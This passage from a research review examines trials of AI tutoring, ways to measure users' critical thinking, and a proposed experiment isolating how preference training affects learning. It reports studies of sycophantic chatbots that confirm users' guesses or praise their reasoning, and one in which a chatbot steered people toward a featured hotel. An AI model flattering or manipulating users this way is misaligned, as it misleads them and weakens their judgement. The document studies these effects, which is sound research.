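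The students without a tutor watched videos unrelated to the GRE, so the trial shows that an hour of AI tutoring beats an hour of not studying, as an hour with a good textbook might too. The tutors were general-purpose language models with brief instructions. Such models normally go through preference training, which evidently doesn't stop them from teaching when told to.

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and Fab AI, reports a longer trial in Sierra Leone in late 2025, with 1,763 pupils in 48 classes. Half of the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in two maths lessons a week for eight weeks. An outside firm wrote and administered the tests. Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the rest, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile, though the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large.

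Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. Many of those experiments tested specially adapted systems, so the average is weak evidence about students who use an ordinary chatbot at home. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), for instance, reports that 165 British pupils did at least as well with Google's tutoring model as with human tutors. But a human tutor checked each of the model's messages before it went out, and changed about a quarter of them by more than a character or two.

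The University of Maryland's own AI tutor seems to have lowered students' grades and participation. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 students there in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. (This is a different Liu from the one who ran the fraction experiments.) Half of 30 instructors, chosen at random, added an assistant based on GPT-4o to their course websites. In sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant, and participation in online discussions, quizzes and assignments was 0.90 lower. Thirty instructors is a small number, and the estimated drop in grades across all courses was smaller, at 0.29. Still, the trial found no evidence that students learned more.

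### Attempts, hints and reasons

About 74% of Maryland students' requests to the assistant sought information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% asked for feedback on their own work. In Sierra Leone, pupils sought direct answers in only 5% of conversations. Guiding questions appeared in 76% of Gemini's messages there, and solutions in 2%. The teacher also set the goal of each lesson, had pupils work in pairs, and led a discussion afterwards, so the difference can't be attributed to Gemini alone.

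In the designs that work, the assistant usually has the learner attempt the problem first, offers hints before solutions, and asks for reasons. An attempt gives learners something to compare with the correct answer. A hint leaves them a step to work out, and asking for reasons can reveal a gap in understanding even when they have guessed correctly. Most trials changed several of these features at once, so it is hard to say which matters most.

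Better evidence comes from experiments in which everyone has the same AI tool but researchers steer some people towards using it as a tutor. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, and steering raised later test scores in four, including the Turkish trial of a chatbot that gave hints. A set sequence of prompts had the largest effect, at 0.78 standard deviations, while a requirement to take notes added only 0.13 to 0.14. In the fifth, Bassner's programming exercise, hints made no clear difference. In the sixth, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not improve their exam results.

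### Making people stop and think

Designers can also make an answer slightly harder to accept. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had 129 university students write a short research proposal, then gave each student eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and the rest had planted faults, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. Students had to accept or reject each suggestion, and half also had to write down why.

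Students who only had to choose accepted 65% of the faulty suggestions, while those who also had to justify their choices accepted 41%. Requiring a justification did not lower acceptance of sound suggestions, which was 81% without it and 86% with it. The students' ability to tell good advice from bad, measured by the signal-detection statistic d′, was about 0.5 without the requirement and 1.3 with it. That difference is close to the improvement that pay and feedback together produced on Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

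Many of the justifications were perfunctory. Students wrote "worth adding" about faulty suggestions, and some rejected every one of them with the same three words. The requirement may have worked partly by slowing students down. Among those who did not accept every suggestion, the typical time spent deciding rose from two minutes to five. Tao and colleagues tested the students' choices while the requirement was in place, so the experiment doesn't show whether the students would stay more careful without it.

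Questions from the assistant can also fail to help. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people judge whether 40 factual claims were true, with optional advice in eight styles. Direct answers and step-by-step explanations improved accuracy. Socratic questions, which pointed to missing evidence by asking about it, added 18 seconds per claim compared with direct answers and did not measurably improve accuracy. This makes sense, because asking how two companies are connected is little help to someone who doesn't know. Each style covered only five claims, so the differences are tentative.

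A different approach is to prepare the user. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people play the part of a language model in training. They predicted words, imitated sample answers, and chose between responses as a reward model would. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. All 274 participants then talked with a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, asked for money for no particular cause, or steered them towards a featured hotel.

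Role-playing reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of the control group were persuaded, about 37% of the role-playing group would be. The result was barely statistically significant, and the chatbot tried to persuade people soon after the lesson. Persuasion also fell when the request was for a real charity, so people may have become more resistant in general rather than better at recognising manipulation.

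Teaching reasoning directly is another option. Mariani, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 1,053 first-year students a business problem along with ChatGPT, a lesson in causal reasoning, both or neither. According to OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), ChatGPT made the work better and more coherent, and the lesson had a separate, complementary effect. But the study assessed the work students handed in, and those with ChatGPT had its help.

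### Why ratings work against friction

Interface researchers call features that make people think "cognitive forcing functions". *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that those most effective against over-reliance have often struck users as frustrating or cumbersome. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) tried a gentler feature, a display that shows writers how much of the AI's text they have reused. It seemed to make them more aware of their borrowing, but only four people tested it.

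The preferences of Sabouri's participants were a poor guide to what helped them. They complained about advice that asked questions, and they wanted short, simple advice. Yet their favourite style surrounded the relevant fact with extra detail, and it brought no clear gain in accuracy. They ranked direct answers no higher than Socratic questions, although of the two only direct answers improved accuracy.

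This is a problem for any system that learns from immediate ratings. Suppose a model responds to a homework question with a hint 30% of the time, and raters prefer the full solution in 60% of comparisons. By the formula for preference training given earlier, hints would fall to 5% of responses at β = 5, without anyone at the company deciding to stop teaching. A penalty on agreement wouldn't prevent this, because a correct solution doesn't endorse any false belief.

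People do not always dislike extra effort, however. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) followed students who practised with a simulated client for five weeks. When they reflected on particular things they had said and got AI feedback, they rated the exercise 1.3 points more useful on a seven-point scale than when they reflected on the whole session without feedback. Reflecting on particular remarks without feedback brought no such increase in ratings. People may accept extra effort more readily when they get something in return.

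Another remedy is to collect the ratings later. A shopper who is told that a television has the feature they want may rate the answer highly before discovering that it was wrong. *RLHS* (2025) proposes hindsight simulation, in which a real or simulated user acts on the chatbot's advice, a model simulates what happens next, and a person or another model then rates the conversation. Raising false hopes no longer earns the chatbot a better rating, because the rater has seen the simulated outcome.

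Ratings given in hindsight would work well for purchases, where a bad outcome appears quickly and is easy to recognise. A loss of skill is harder to simulate, because that would require a realistic account of how people learn and forget. Real users might not notice the loss either. For a tutoring system, a student's score on an unaided test a week later would be a better reward than a rating given at the same time.

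### Study modes

AI companies have so far dealt with the problem mainly by offering separate learning modes. ChatGPT has study mode and Gemini has Guided Learning. Claude's Learning Mode asks follow-up questions and encourages reflection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches study mode for ChatGPT*.

Study mode runs on written instructions that tell the model to guide students in steps and check their understanding. The Decoder points out that such instructions are easy to revise but may give inconsistent results. With similar instructions, the chatbot in the Carnegie Mellon proof course gave way when a student insisted. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* says the company plans to train the behaviour into its main models once it has learned what works, partly from student feedback. If that feedback consists of immediate ratings, the training could weaken the behaviour instead.

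OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) gives early results from a trial with more than 300 university students. Students with ChatGPT's study mode scored about 15% higher in a microeconomics exam than those who studied with Google Search and YouTube. In neuroscience there was no distinguishable difference, though technical problems had reduced some students' study time. No group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial can't show that guidance works better than quick answers. A larger study in Estonia, with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18, is meant to follow them for several months.

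### Who benefits

Good design can remove the harm in some settings and even produce a gain, but mostly for people who use the assistant as its designers intended. A student who just wants the answer can leave study mode or open another chatbot. Educational software has long had this problem. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use such programs as directed. But half of 6,000 pupils in Arizona solved at least two problems a week with an AI maths tutor called Goblins, perhaps because their teachers assigned the work. Those pupils did better in the year-end test, but that may be because they were keener on maths.

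The benefits also tend to go to people who are already ahead. In Sierra Leone, pupils who started with stronger maths gained more. If gains rose in a straight line with starting scores, pupils one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 0.45 for those one standard deviation above. In Maryland, the estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

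Findings about working adults are mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In another experiment, adults with less education kept some of their gains when they worked without AI. The Stanford SCALE Initiative's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 causal studies in education, up from 20 in its March review, but still warns against applying the findings broadly to American schools.

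## Which measurements would show a decline in critical thinking?

If people's critical thinking declined, they would do worse on tasks that require judgement when working unaided. The most quoted studies measured other things, such as brain activity during a task or how hard people felt they were working.

### Less effort with a tool

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks and rated whether six kinds of mental activity, from recalling facts to evaluating ideas, took more or less effort with AI than without it. They reported less effort in 55% of ratings for evaluation and in 69–79% for the other five activities. They said they thought critically in 59% of the tasks, and were less likely to say so when they had more confidence in the AI.

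Lee and colleagues give four possible reasons for a lower effort rating. People may have done the same thinking with the AI's support, handed the thinking to the AI, or thought less altogether. They may also have confused effort in general with the effort of thinking critically, as some participants did when they were satisfied with the AI's answer. The survey can't show which of these happened, and Lee and colleagues make no claim about causes. Some work also became harder. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to find relevant laws had to spend time checking them, because ChatGPT tended to make things up.

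Even if everyone had thought less while using AI, they might still think as well as ever without it. Effort ratings don't measure that ability, so to find out whether it has declined, we have to test people without AI. Such tests are worth doing because years of relying on AI might well weaken the ability. Lee and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's argument from 1983 that automating routine work deprives people of the practice they need when something unusual happens.

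*Your Brain on ChatGPT* has the same limitation. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The main result, as Alam (2026) summarises it in *PAUSE*, was that the ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the brain vary together. According to Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?*, 83% of those who used only ChatGPT had trouble quoting from essays they had written minutes earlier.

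An easier task would explain both findings, because people who let a chatbot draft their sentences have less to plan and less reason to remember the wording. Kosmyna stressed that the brain differences were not in areas used as a measure of intelligence. Undark adds that the sample was small and came from one part of the United States, and that brain recordings can't capture everything involved in critical thinking.

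The final session is better evidence of ability, because the ChatGPT group then wrote without help. Alam reports that some effects lingered. But only 18 of the 54 people took part, and some of them had switched the other way, from no tools to ChatGPT. The group without tools had also practised unaided writing in three earlier sessions, so the ChatGPT users may just have been less used to the task. Weaker connectivity also would not show that their arguments were worse. To find that out, graders would have to mark the reasoning in the essays without knowing which tools each writer had used.

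### Correlations with AI use

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people about their AI use, cognitive offloading and critical thinking. PsyPost's *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* (2025) says the survey combined self-ratings of critical thinking with performance-based questions, and that Gerlich also interviewed 50 participants. People who used AI more had lower critical-thinking scores, especially if they were young, and Gerlich attributed the link to offloading on the basis of a statistical analysis.

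The cause could run the other way, since people who find analysis difficult or unpleasant have more reason to ask a chatbot. The analysis of offloading does not rule this out. In a simple chain of causes, the correlation between the first and last variables equals the product of the correlations between adjacent ones. Suppose AI use correlates at 0.6 with offloading, and offloading at −0.5 with critical thinking. If AI use increases offloading, which then weakens critical thinking, AI use should correlate at −0.3 with critical thinking. The same three correlations would appear if weak critical thinkers offload more and therefore use more AI, so a survey that questions people only once can't distinguish the two explanations.

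Bari, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, gave seven short reasoning questions to 22 people, most of them students. People with lower scores tended to agree more strongly that "AI has reduced my patience to struggle with problems" (a correlation of −0.36). Agreement reflects how people feel about AI rather than how much they use it, and people who often get stuck on puzzles might feel impatient and blame AI. With 22 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.68 to +0.07, and Bari and colleagues rightly call their findings exploratory.

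### Asking people about themselves

Researchers have begun to write questionnaires specifically about AI. One, from *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025), has 13 statements about checking the AI's answers, wanting to understand how it works and reflecting on its wider effects. Its reliability was moderate when people answered it twice, with scores correlating at 0.70 after one week and 0.65 after two, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Scores were almost unrelated to people's general tendency to present themselves favourably.

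Questionnaire scores only weakly predict performance. Lau and colleagues had 191 people judge 12 statements from a chatbot, some with broken or irrelevant links as evidence. People who scored one point higher on the questionnaire's five-point scale were about 7 percentage points more accurate, but their scores explained only 6% of the variation in accuracy. In another sample, questionnaire scores explained 1% of the variation in results on the Cognitive Reflection Test, the set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers that Shaw and Nave adapted.

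More frequent AI users scored higher on Lau's scale, whereas heavier users in Gerlich's study scored lower on a different measure, so a researcher could find a reassuring or an alarming correlation depending on the questionnaire. Frequent users may have scored higher on Lau's scale because they had learned to check the AI's answers, or just because they had more occasions to do so. Self-ratings could also miss a decline, because people who had become worse at noticing errors might not notice the change in themselves.

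Alam's PAUSE is a free online self-check that scores people's offloading from 0 to 100 in four areas of life. Alam says there is no evidence that it is reliable or valid, and chose the boundaries between "mild", "moderate" and "strong" to make the scores easy to read. PAUSE may prompt someone to think about their habits, but it can't measure a decline.

Records of behaviour are more promising. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, recorded what 40 software developers did on their computers and used a language model to estimate the steps each AI-assisted part of the work would have taken without AI. The score is

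(steps without AI − actual steps) / steps without AI

If a developer took 10 steps and the same work would have taken 16 without AI, the 6 steps saved give a score of 6/16, or 0.375. Developers with a one-hour limit averaged 0.45, compared with 0.31 for those with four hours. The two groups rated their own mental load almost the same, at 3.63 and 3.56, so self-reports alone would not have shown this difference.

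Developers who offloaded more generally understood their finished program less well, but some with high scores understood it well, apparently because they had used the AI to learn. The score also depends on a model's estimate of how an average person would work. In a study of decline, it would be most useful for measuring how much thinking people hand over, which researchers could compare with how well those people later reason alone.

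### Standard tests

The Cognitive Reflection Test is short but stable. When 3,302 people took the original three-question version twice, typically about seven months apart, their scores correlated at 0.81. Still, more than a third got a different score the second time, so a one-point drop means little for any one person.

Reliability also affects how large a study must be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers need about 390 people in each group if they test people only afterwards. Testing everyone beforehand as well reduces this to about 135 per group if the two scores correlate at 0.81, or about 225 if they correlate at 0.65.

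Researchers have long disagreed about whether the Cognitive Reflection Test mostly measures mathematical ability. *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between researchers on different sides, found that an eight-question version predicted other outcomes better than eight equally hard maths questions with no tempting wrong answer. The paper attributes this advantage to reflection. The test therefore measures part of critical thinking, the habit of questioning one's first idea, but it doesn't require people to weigh evidence or judge an argument.

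The Cognitive Reflection Test's questions have also become well known. In *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim*, Haigh (2016) found that more than half of 142 volunteers had already seen at least one of the three questions. Those volunteers averaged 2.36 right answers, compared with 1.48 for the rest. Stieger and Reips (2016), in *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, found a similar but smaller advantage among 2,272 people.

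Familiarity seems to explain little of this gap. *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test* (Meyer, Zhou and Frederick, 2018) tracked 14,053 online workers who took the test up to 25 times. Each repeat added an average of only 0.024 correct answers out of three. People who are good at such puzzles are more likely to remember them. Among workers who had definitely seen all three questions, those who recalled all three averaged 1.97 correct answers, and those who recalled none averaged 1.10. Excluding everyone who recognises a question would therefore remove many of the best reasoners. But these data are from 2013 to 2015, before participants could paste a question into a chatbot, so unsupervised scores are harder to trust now.

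New questions avoid some of these problems. *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test* (Thomson and Oppenheimer, 2016) proposed a second version of the test, which Lau and colleagues used. One question is how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. The answer is none, and only 35% of Lau's participants got it right. But 84% correctly answered how many sheep a farmer has left when all but eight die, so that question would reveal little about people who already reason fairly well.

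Two broader tests come closer to what people usually mean by critical thinking. The Watson–Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal uses multiple-choice questions about inferences, hidden assumptions and the strength of arguments. In the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, people read about everyday situations and respond in their own words before choosing from a list. The written part is especially relevant because someone used to reviewing finished answers might still recognise a good criticism on a list but struggle to come up with one.

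Alam objects that Watson–Glaser is costly, generic and older than today's chatbots. Cost is an obstacle, and written answers also need trained markers. But a generic test can help show whether a loss has spread beyond the tasks people hand to AI. It could miss a loss confined to one field, since a doctor who has become worse at spotting tumours may still be good at spotting a weak argument.

People also tend to score higher the second time they take a test because they know what to expect, and this practice effect can hide a decline. If practice adds three points and a term of chatbot use takes away three, the average stays the same. Researchers can detect the loss by giving the same tests to a group that did not use the chatbot, whose average would rise by three points.

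### Finding errors

The most direct test is to give people material that contains mistakes and see whether they find them. Researchers must include sound material too, because someone who objects to everything will catch every error. Suppose one reader flags 8 of 10 flawed passages and 2 of 10 sound ones, while another flags 9 flawed passages and 7 sound ones. The second reader finds more errors but is worse at telling flawed passages from sound ones. Using the discrimination formula given earlier, d′ is about 1.7 for the first reader and 0.8 for the second.

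Lau's fact-checking task is a useful model because it resembles everyday chatbot use, but it has two problems. Some participants used search engines or other AI tools, which is sensible but doesn't show what they can do alone. The scoring also treated "unsure" as a wrong answer, which penalised people who rightly withheld judgement. Asking participants how confident they were would avoid this.

### Confidence and the Brier score

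People are well calibrated if they are right about 70% of the time when they say they are 70% sure. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts, measures how far stated confidence is from what turned out to be true:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each answer ten open questions and get seven right.

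| Person | Stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% on every answer | 0.21 |
| Ben | 95% on every answer | 0.27 |
| Chloe | 100% on five answers, all right; 40% on five, two of them right | 0.12 |

Ben's seven right answers add 0.0025 each and his three wrong ones 0.9025 each, for a total of 2.725, or 0.27 per question. He would have done better, scoring 0.25, by saying 50% every time. Ana is as accurate as Ben but scores better because her confidence matches her accuracy. Chloe does best because she also knows which of her answers are doubtful, and so which ones to check.

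People get the best score on average by stating what they believe. But the score combines how much they know with how well they judge their own knowledge. Someone who got only five answers right and said 50% each time would score 0.25, better than Ben. A study should therefore also report accuracy and average confidence separately.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 19 points among people working alone and by 26 points among those with a chatbot. Nobody knows whether months of use would leave people more overconfident once they no longer had the chatbot.

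### Persistence

Persistence is harder to measure, because giving up on a dull puzzle is sometimes the right decision. Speed is also a poor measure of critical thinking. Among workers who took the reflection test twice in a study by Meyer and colleagues, the typical time fell from 43 seconds to 27, while the average score rose slightly, from 1.44 to 1.52.

For a better measure, researchers would use problems that most participants can solve with several minutes' work, and pay a small amount for each solution. They would record how often participants give up and whether those participants had made progress before giving up. They should also repeat the test on another day, when any annoyance at losing the assistant has passed.

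### A battery for an actual study

No single test covers evaluating arguments, noticing errors and persisting. The following battery would take about an hour.

| Component | Time | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday arguments in the Halpern style, with written answers before multiple choice | 20 minutes | Tests whether people can produce a criticism as well as recognise one |
| Twenty short passages, ten with a planted error, and a confidence rating for each | 20 minutes | Gives both d′ and a Brier score |
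| Five new trick questions and five equally hard ones with no tempting answer | 10 minutes | Separates a failure to reflect from weak maths |
| Two hard but solvable problems that people may abandon | 10 minutes | Measures persistence |

Researchers should choose error-finding as the main outcome in advance, because users most need this skill when a chatbot is wrong. Testing five outcomes separately, each with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, would give about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm if the outcomes were independent. Half of the passages should cover the subject people used the assistant for, and half another subject. If people did worse only on the first subject, the decline would be limited to that subject, whereas doing worse on both would mean it had spread to problems they had never given the assistant.

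Since the passages would be new, researchers would first have to give them twice to a separate group to see how stable the scores are. They would also need two versions of every component. Half of the participants would take version A before the study and version B after it, and the rest would do the reverse, so that a harder version would not be mistaken for a decline. To make the trick questions less obvious, researchers can mix them with ordinary ones, as in *Working memory and vocabulary knowledge sustain activation of the literal meaning*.

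Participants should take the tests under supervision, without AI, and at the same point in each session. *Cognitive Reflection Test* (Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei, 2015) pooled 118 studies and found that people scored lower when the reflection test came at the end of an experiment. If one group did more tiring work before the tests than the other, fatigue could be mistaken for a loss of ability.

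The study should measure AI use from activity records where participants agree, since people may not remember how much they delegated. A short questionnaire is also worth adding, with one question on whether participants think their reasoning has changed. Participants whose test scores fell but who reported no decline would be unlikely to correct the problem on their own.

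## What experiment would separate the effect of preference training from that of easy answers?

In the larger of their two experiments on fractions, Liu and colleagues found that people who had practised with GPT-5 scored 0.20 standard deviations lower on the unaided test than people who had practised without it. Easy answers could account for the whole gap, or for only 0.05 of it, with the other 0.15 coming from what GPT-5 had learned about pleasing people. The results fit either explanation because the experiment compared an assistant with no assistant. Most trials of unaided performance make the same comparison, and repeating them with more people would only measure the combined effect more precisely.

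Comparing two chatbots can't isolate the effect of preference training if they differ only in their instructions. Cheng and colleagues told one copy of GPT-4o to treat users' actions as reasonable and justified, and another to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. Both copies had gone through the same preference training, so the comparison shows how people respond to an assistant that takes their side, regardless of why it does. The copies also reached opposite conclusions, which makes it hard to separate the effect of those conclusions from that of an agreeable manner.

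The experiment proposed below would compare the same model before and after preference training by testing how well users of each version later reason without it. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, but several studies include parts of the design.

### The closest studies

Wen and colleagues compared models before and after preference training, but their evaluators only judged the models' answers and were never tested themselves afterwards. Dalmiere and colleagues also compared stages of training, but they measured changes of opinion, not reasoning. They estimated the effect of preference optimisation at 0.03 standard deviations. With about 175 people in each group, the true effect could be anywhere from about −0.18 to +0.24, so they could have missed an effect as large as the one in Liu's experiment.

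The number puzzle in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* is a useful model for a different reason. In that experiment, the choice among true examples was enough to change what people worked out. The hidden rule was that all three numbers had to be even, and the researchers told the chatbot to give only examples that obeyed it. When the chatbot chose examples that also fitted the participant's guess, 8.4% of people found the rule, compared with 29.5% when the examples came from a random list.

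About as few people found the rule with the ordinary chatbot (5.9%) as with the one that confirmed their guesses. Batista and Griffiths name preference training as one possible cause. Others are that the model treats a request for help as a request for confirmation, or that it tends to continue a text in keeping with what the user has already written. They leave separating these causes to future research.

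### Five groups

All the chatbots in the proposed experiment would start from one model that had gone through instruction tuning only, meaning it had learned from examples of requests and good replies but not from ratings. Such models are publicly available. *Users as Annotators* (2025), for instance, starts its preference training from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at this stage. That project used about 20,000 comparisons from 400 simulated users, but this experiment would need ratings from real people because it tests how their preferences affect the answers. It should also test the models' general knowledge and arithmetic after training, as that project did, because a model that had become less competent might affect people for reasons unrelated to pleasing them.

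Researchers would assign participants at random to one of five groups.

| Group | What people can use while practising |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | The starting model |
| Preference-trained | The same model after training on ratings |
| Agreement penalised | The same model after training on ratings, with points deducted for agreeing with the user |
| Reference text | A plain page that gives the same answers, with no chat |
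| No assistant | Nothing |

In every group except the last, half the people would get full answers and half would get hints. If critical thinking weakens from lack of practice, hints should prevent most of the decline, whichever model writes them.

Participants would practise judging claims and arguments in three short sessions a week for four weeks. Before opening the assistant, they would click the answer they were leaning towards, which gives the assistant an opinion to agree or disagree with. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), an experiment with novices trying to improve faulty machine-learning programs, participants wrote down their hypotheses before talking to the chatbot. A single click would be better here, because writing out an attempt might itself protect people from the loss the experiment is meant to detect.

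Participants should be free not to use the assistant, and the researchers should record how often they open it. If people consult the preference-trained model more often, training on ratings could reduce their practice at critical thinking just by making the assistant more inviting. That result would also support the part of the superstimulus claim about return visits.

### The same conclusions for everyone

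A preference-trained model may be right more or less often than the model it started from, and this alone could change how people learn. The researchers should therefore decide in advance what the assistant will conclude on each problem. For example, it could be right on four problems out of five and give a particular wrong answer on the fifth. Each model would write many answers to each problem, and the researchers would keep only those with the chosen conclusion. During a conversation, a checking program would discard any reply that departed from it. All participants would then see the same errors on the same problems, and only the selection of facts and the wording would differ.

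Answers should also arrive after the same short delay in every group. Speed is central to the offloading explanation, and a system that drafts many replies and picks one is slower than one that writes a single reply.

Fixing the conclusions would, in theory, make the model penalised for agreement write exactly what the preference-trained model writes, so comparing them would be useless. In the formula that Shapira and colleagues derived, the penalty multiplies the probability of every agreeing answer by the same factor. That factor cancels out if the researchers keep only answers that endorse the user's mistake, or only answers that correct it.

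Measuring agreement by degrees solves this, and Shapira and colleagues' general definition allows it. A detector could score how much an answer praises the user's reasoning or leaves out objections to it. If two assistants then told a user that they were wrong, one after several compliments and the other with a plain list of reasons, the first would receive the larger penalty. Ibrahim and colleagues made a similar separation by giving their sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants identical instructions on tone and format, so that they differed only in how they responded to people's opinions.

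The fixed design also excludes any harm that ratings might do by making errors more common or by leading models to give full answers instead of hints. Researchers can estimate both effects by letting the models answer freely and counting the errors and full answers. Suppose the instruction-tuned model gives a full solution to 70% of requests and the preference-trained model to 95%, and that people who get full answers score 0.2 standard deviations below people who get hints. The additional full solutions would then lower users' average score by about 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 standard deviations. A report that gave only the fixed comparison would miss this and wrongly conclude that ratings were harmless.

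### Three quantities to estimate

The experiment would estimate three effects on unaided scores:

effect of access = instruction-tuned group − no-assistant group

effect of preference training = preference-trained group − instruction-tuned group

slope with dose = change in score for each unit of optimisation pressure

The first two differences add up to the gap that an ordinary trial would measure. If the instruction-tuned group scored 0.05 lower than the people with no assistant, and the preference-trained group scored 0.15 lower than the instruction-tuned group, an ordinary trial of the preference-trained model would find a gap of 0.20.

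Comparing chatbot users with readers of the reference text would divide the effect of access further, because conversation has effects of its own, whatever the training. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o changed political opinions 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. If chatbot users lost more critical thinking than readers of the text did, the conversational format could be responsible.

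Everyone would take an unaided test before the first session, right after the last one and again four weeks later. Finding planted errors would again be the main outcome. Scores from the practice sessions could not replace these tests. In the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people who used AI help placed an average of 0.22 fewer objects correctly per minute once they no longer had it. People who had not used it improved by 0.15.

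A loss that appeared only in the immediate test might just reflect annoyance or a lack of warm-up. The later test is therefore more important, although people may use other chatbots before taking it.

### Varying the dose

If optimising for human ratings weakens users' critical thinking, optimising more strongly should usually weaken it more. A second experiment could test this with best-of-N selection. The instruction-tuned model would write N drafts, all reaching the required conclusion, and participants would see the one that scored highest. N = 1 involves no selection, and raising N to 4, 16 and 64 would select more and more strongly for high scores.

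The size of the dose follows from how selection changes the probabilities. Give each possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's answers that score no higher. If no answers tie, selection makes an answer of rank u more likely by a factor of N × u^(N−1). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average logarithm of that factor among the selected answers:

KL = ln N + (N − 1) × average of ln u

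Among selected answers, the average of ln u is −1/N, so

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Ties make the KL divergence smaller, so this formula gives an upper limit. The result is in nats because the logarithms are natural.

| Drafts (N) | Average rank of the chosen answer | KL, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98% | 3.17 |

Going from 16 drafts to 64 adds more to the KL than going from 4 to 16, but barely changes the average rank. The same results could therefore form differently shaped curves on the two scales, so the researchers should choose one scale in advance.

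The real dose may be smaller than either scale suggests. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), picking the best of 16 answers from an open model brought only a modest benefit, probably because the 16 were too alike. If 64 drafts contain almost the same facts in almost the same words, choosing among them changes little, so researchers should also report how the selected answers differ in predicted rating, length, praise and number of claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues selected replies for persuasiveness, their open models made about one more checkable claim per conversation.

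Steering vectors, which Kirk and colleagues used in their month-long trial, offer finer control and are hard for users to override. When simulated users asked for a different conversational style, the scores of strongly steered models moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while those of models given their style in written instructions moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points. A participant who told a preference-trained assistant to stop flattering them could similarly weaken the treatment they received.

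But a steering vector increases a trait that researchers have chosen, which may not be what raters reward. It can also change other traits. When Kirk and colleagues tested their friendliness vector before their trial, sycophancy scores rose from 37% at the lowest setting to 89% at the highest. Best-of-N selection is the better test of whether ratings do harm, because the reward model can favour anything that raters liked. If that test found harm, steering could help identify which trait caused it.

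### How many people it would take

For a comparison of two groups, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations. With a pretest that correlates at r with the final scores, researchers can multiply n by 1 − r², which is 0.51 when r is 0.7.

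| Difference to detect | People per group, no pretest | With a pretest correlated at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 801 |

The experiment should be able to detect a difference of 0.1, because Liu and colleagues' figure of 0.20 combined the effects of access and training. If both do harm, training accounts for only part of that figure. Five groups of 801 make about 4,000 people, so the researchers would have to recruit about 4,700 if 15% drop out.

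This is far more than most existing studies have. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, aimed for 800 people in their live chat experiment to detect an effect of 0.1. By the formula above, two groups of 400 give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 but only about a 29% chance of detecting one of 0.1. The shortfall made little difference to their conclusions because the effects they found were much larger.

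Testing whether hints reduce the harm from preference training takes more people than measuring the average harm. Researchers must estimate the harm separately in the half of participants with hints and the half without, then subtract one estimate from the other. This difference is twice as uncertain as the average effect, so detecting one of the same size takes four times as many people.

Suppose preference training lowers scores by 0.2 with full answers and not at all with hints. Groups of 801 would be large enough to detect that difference of 0.2. If hints only halved the harm, from 0.2 to 0.1, the researchers would need about 3,200 people per group. They should therefore plan to detect only a large protective effect, and not treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence that hints don't help.

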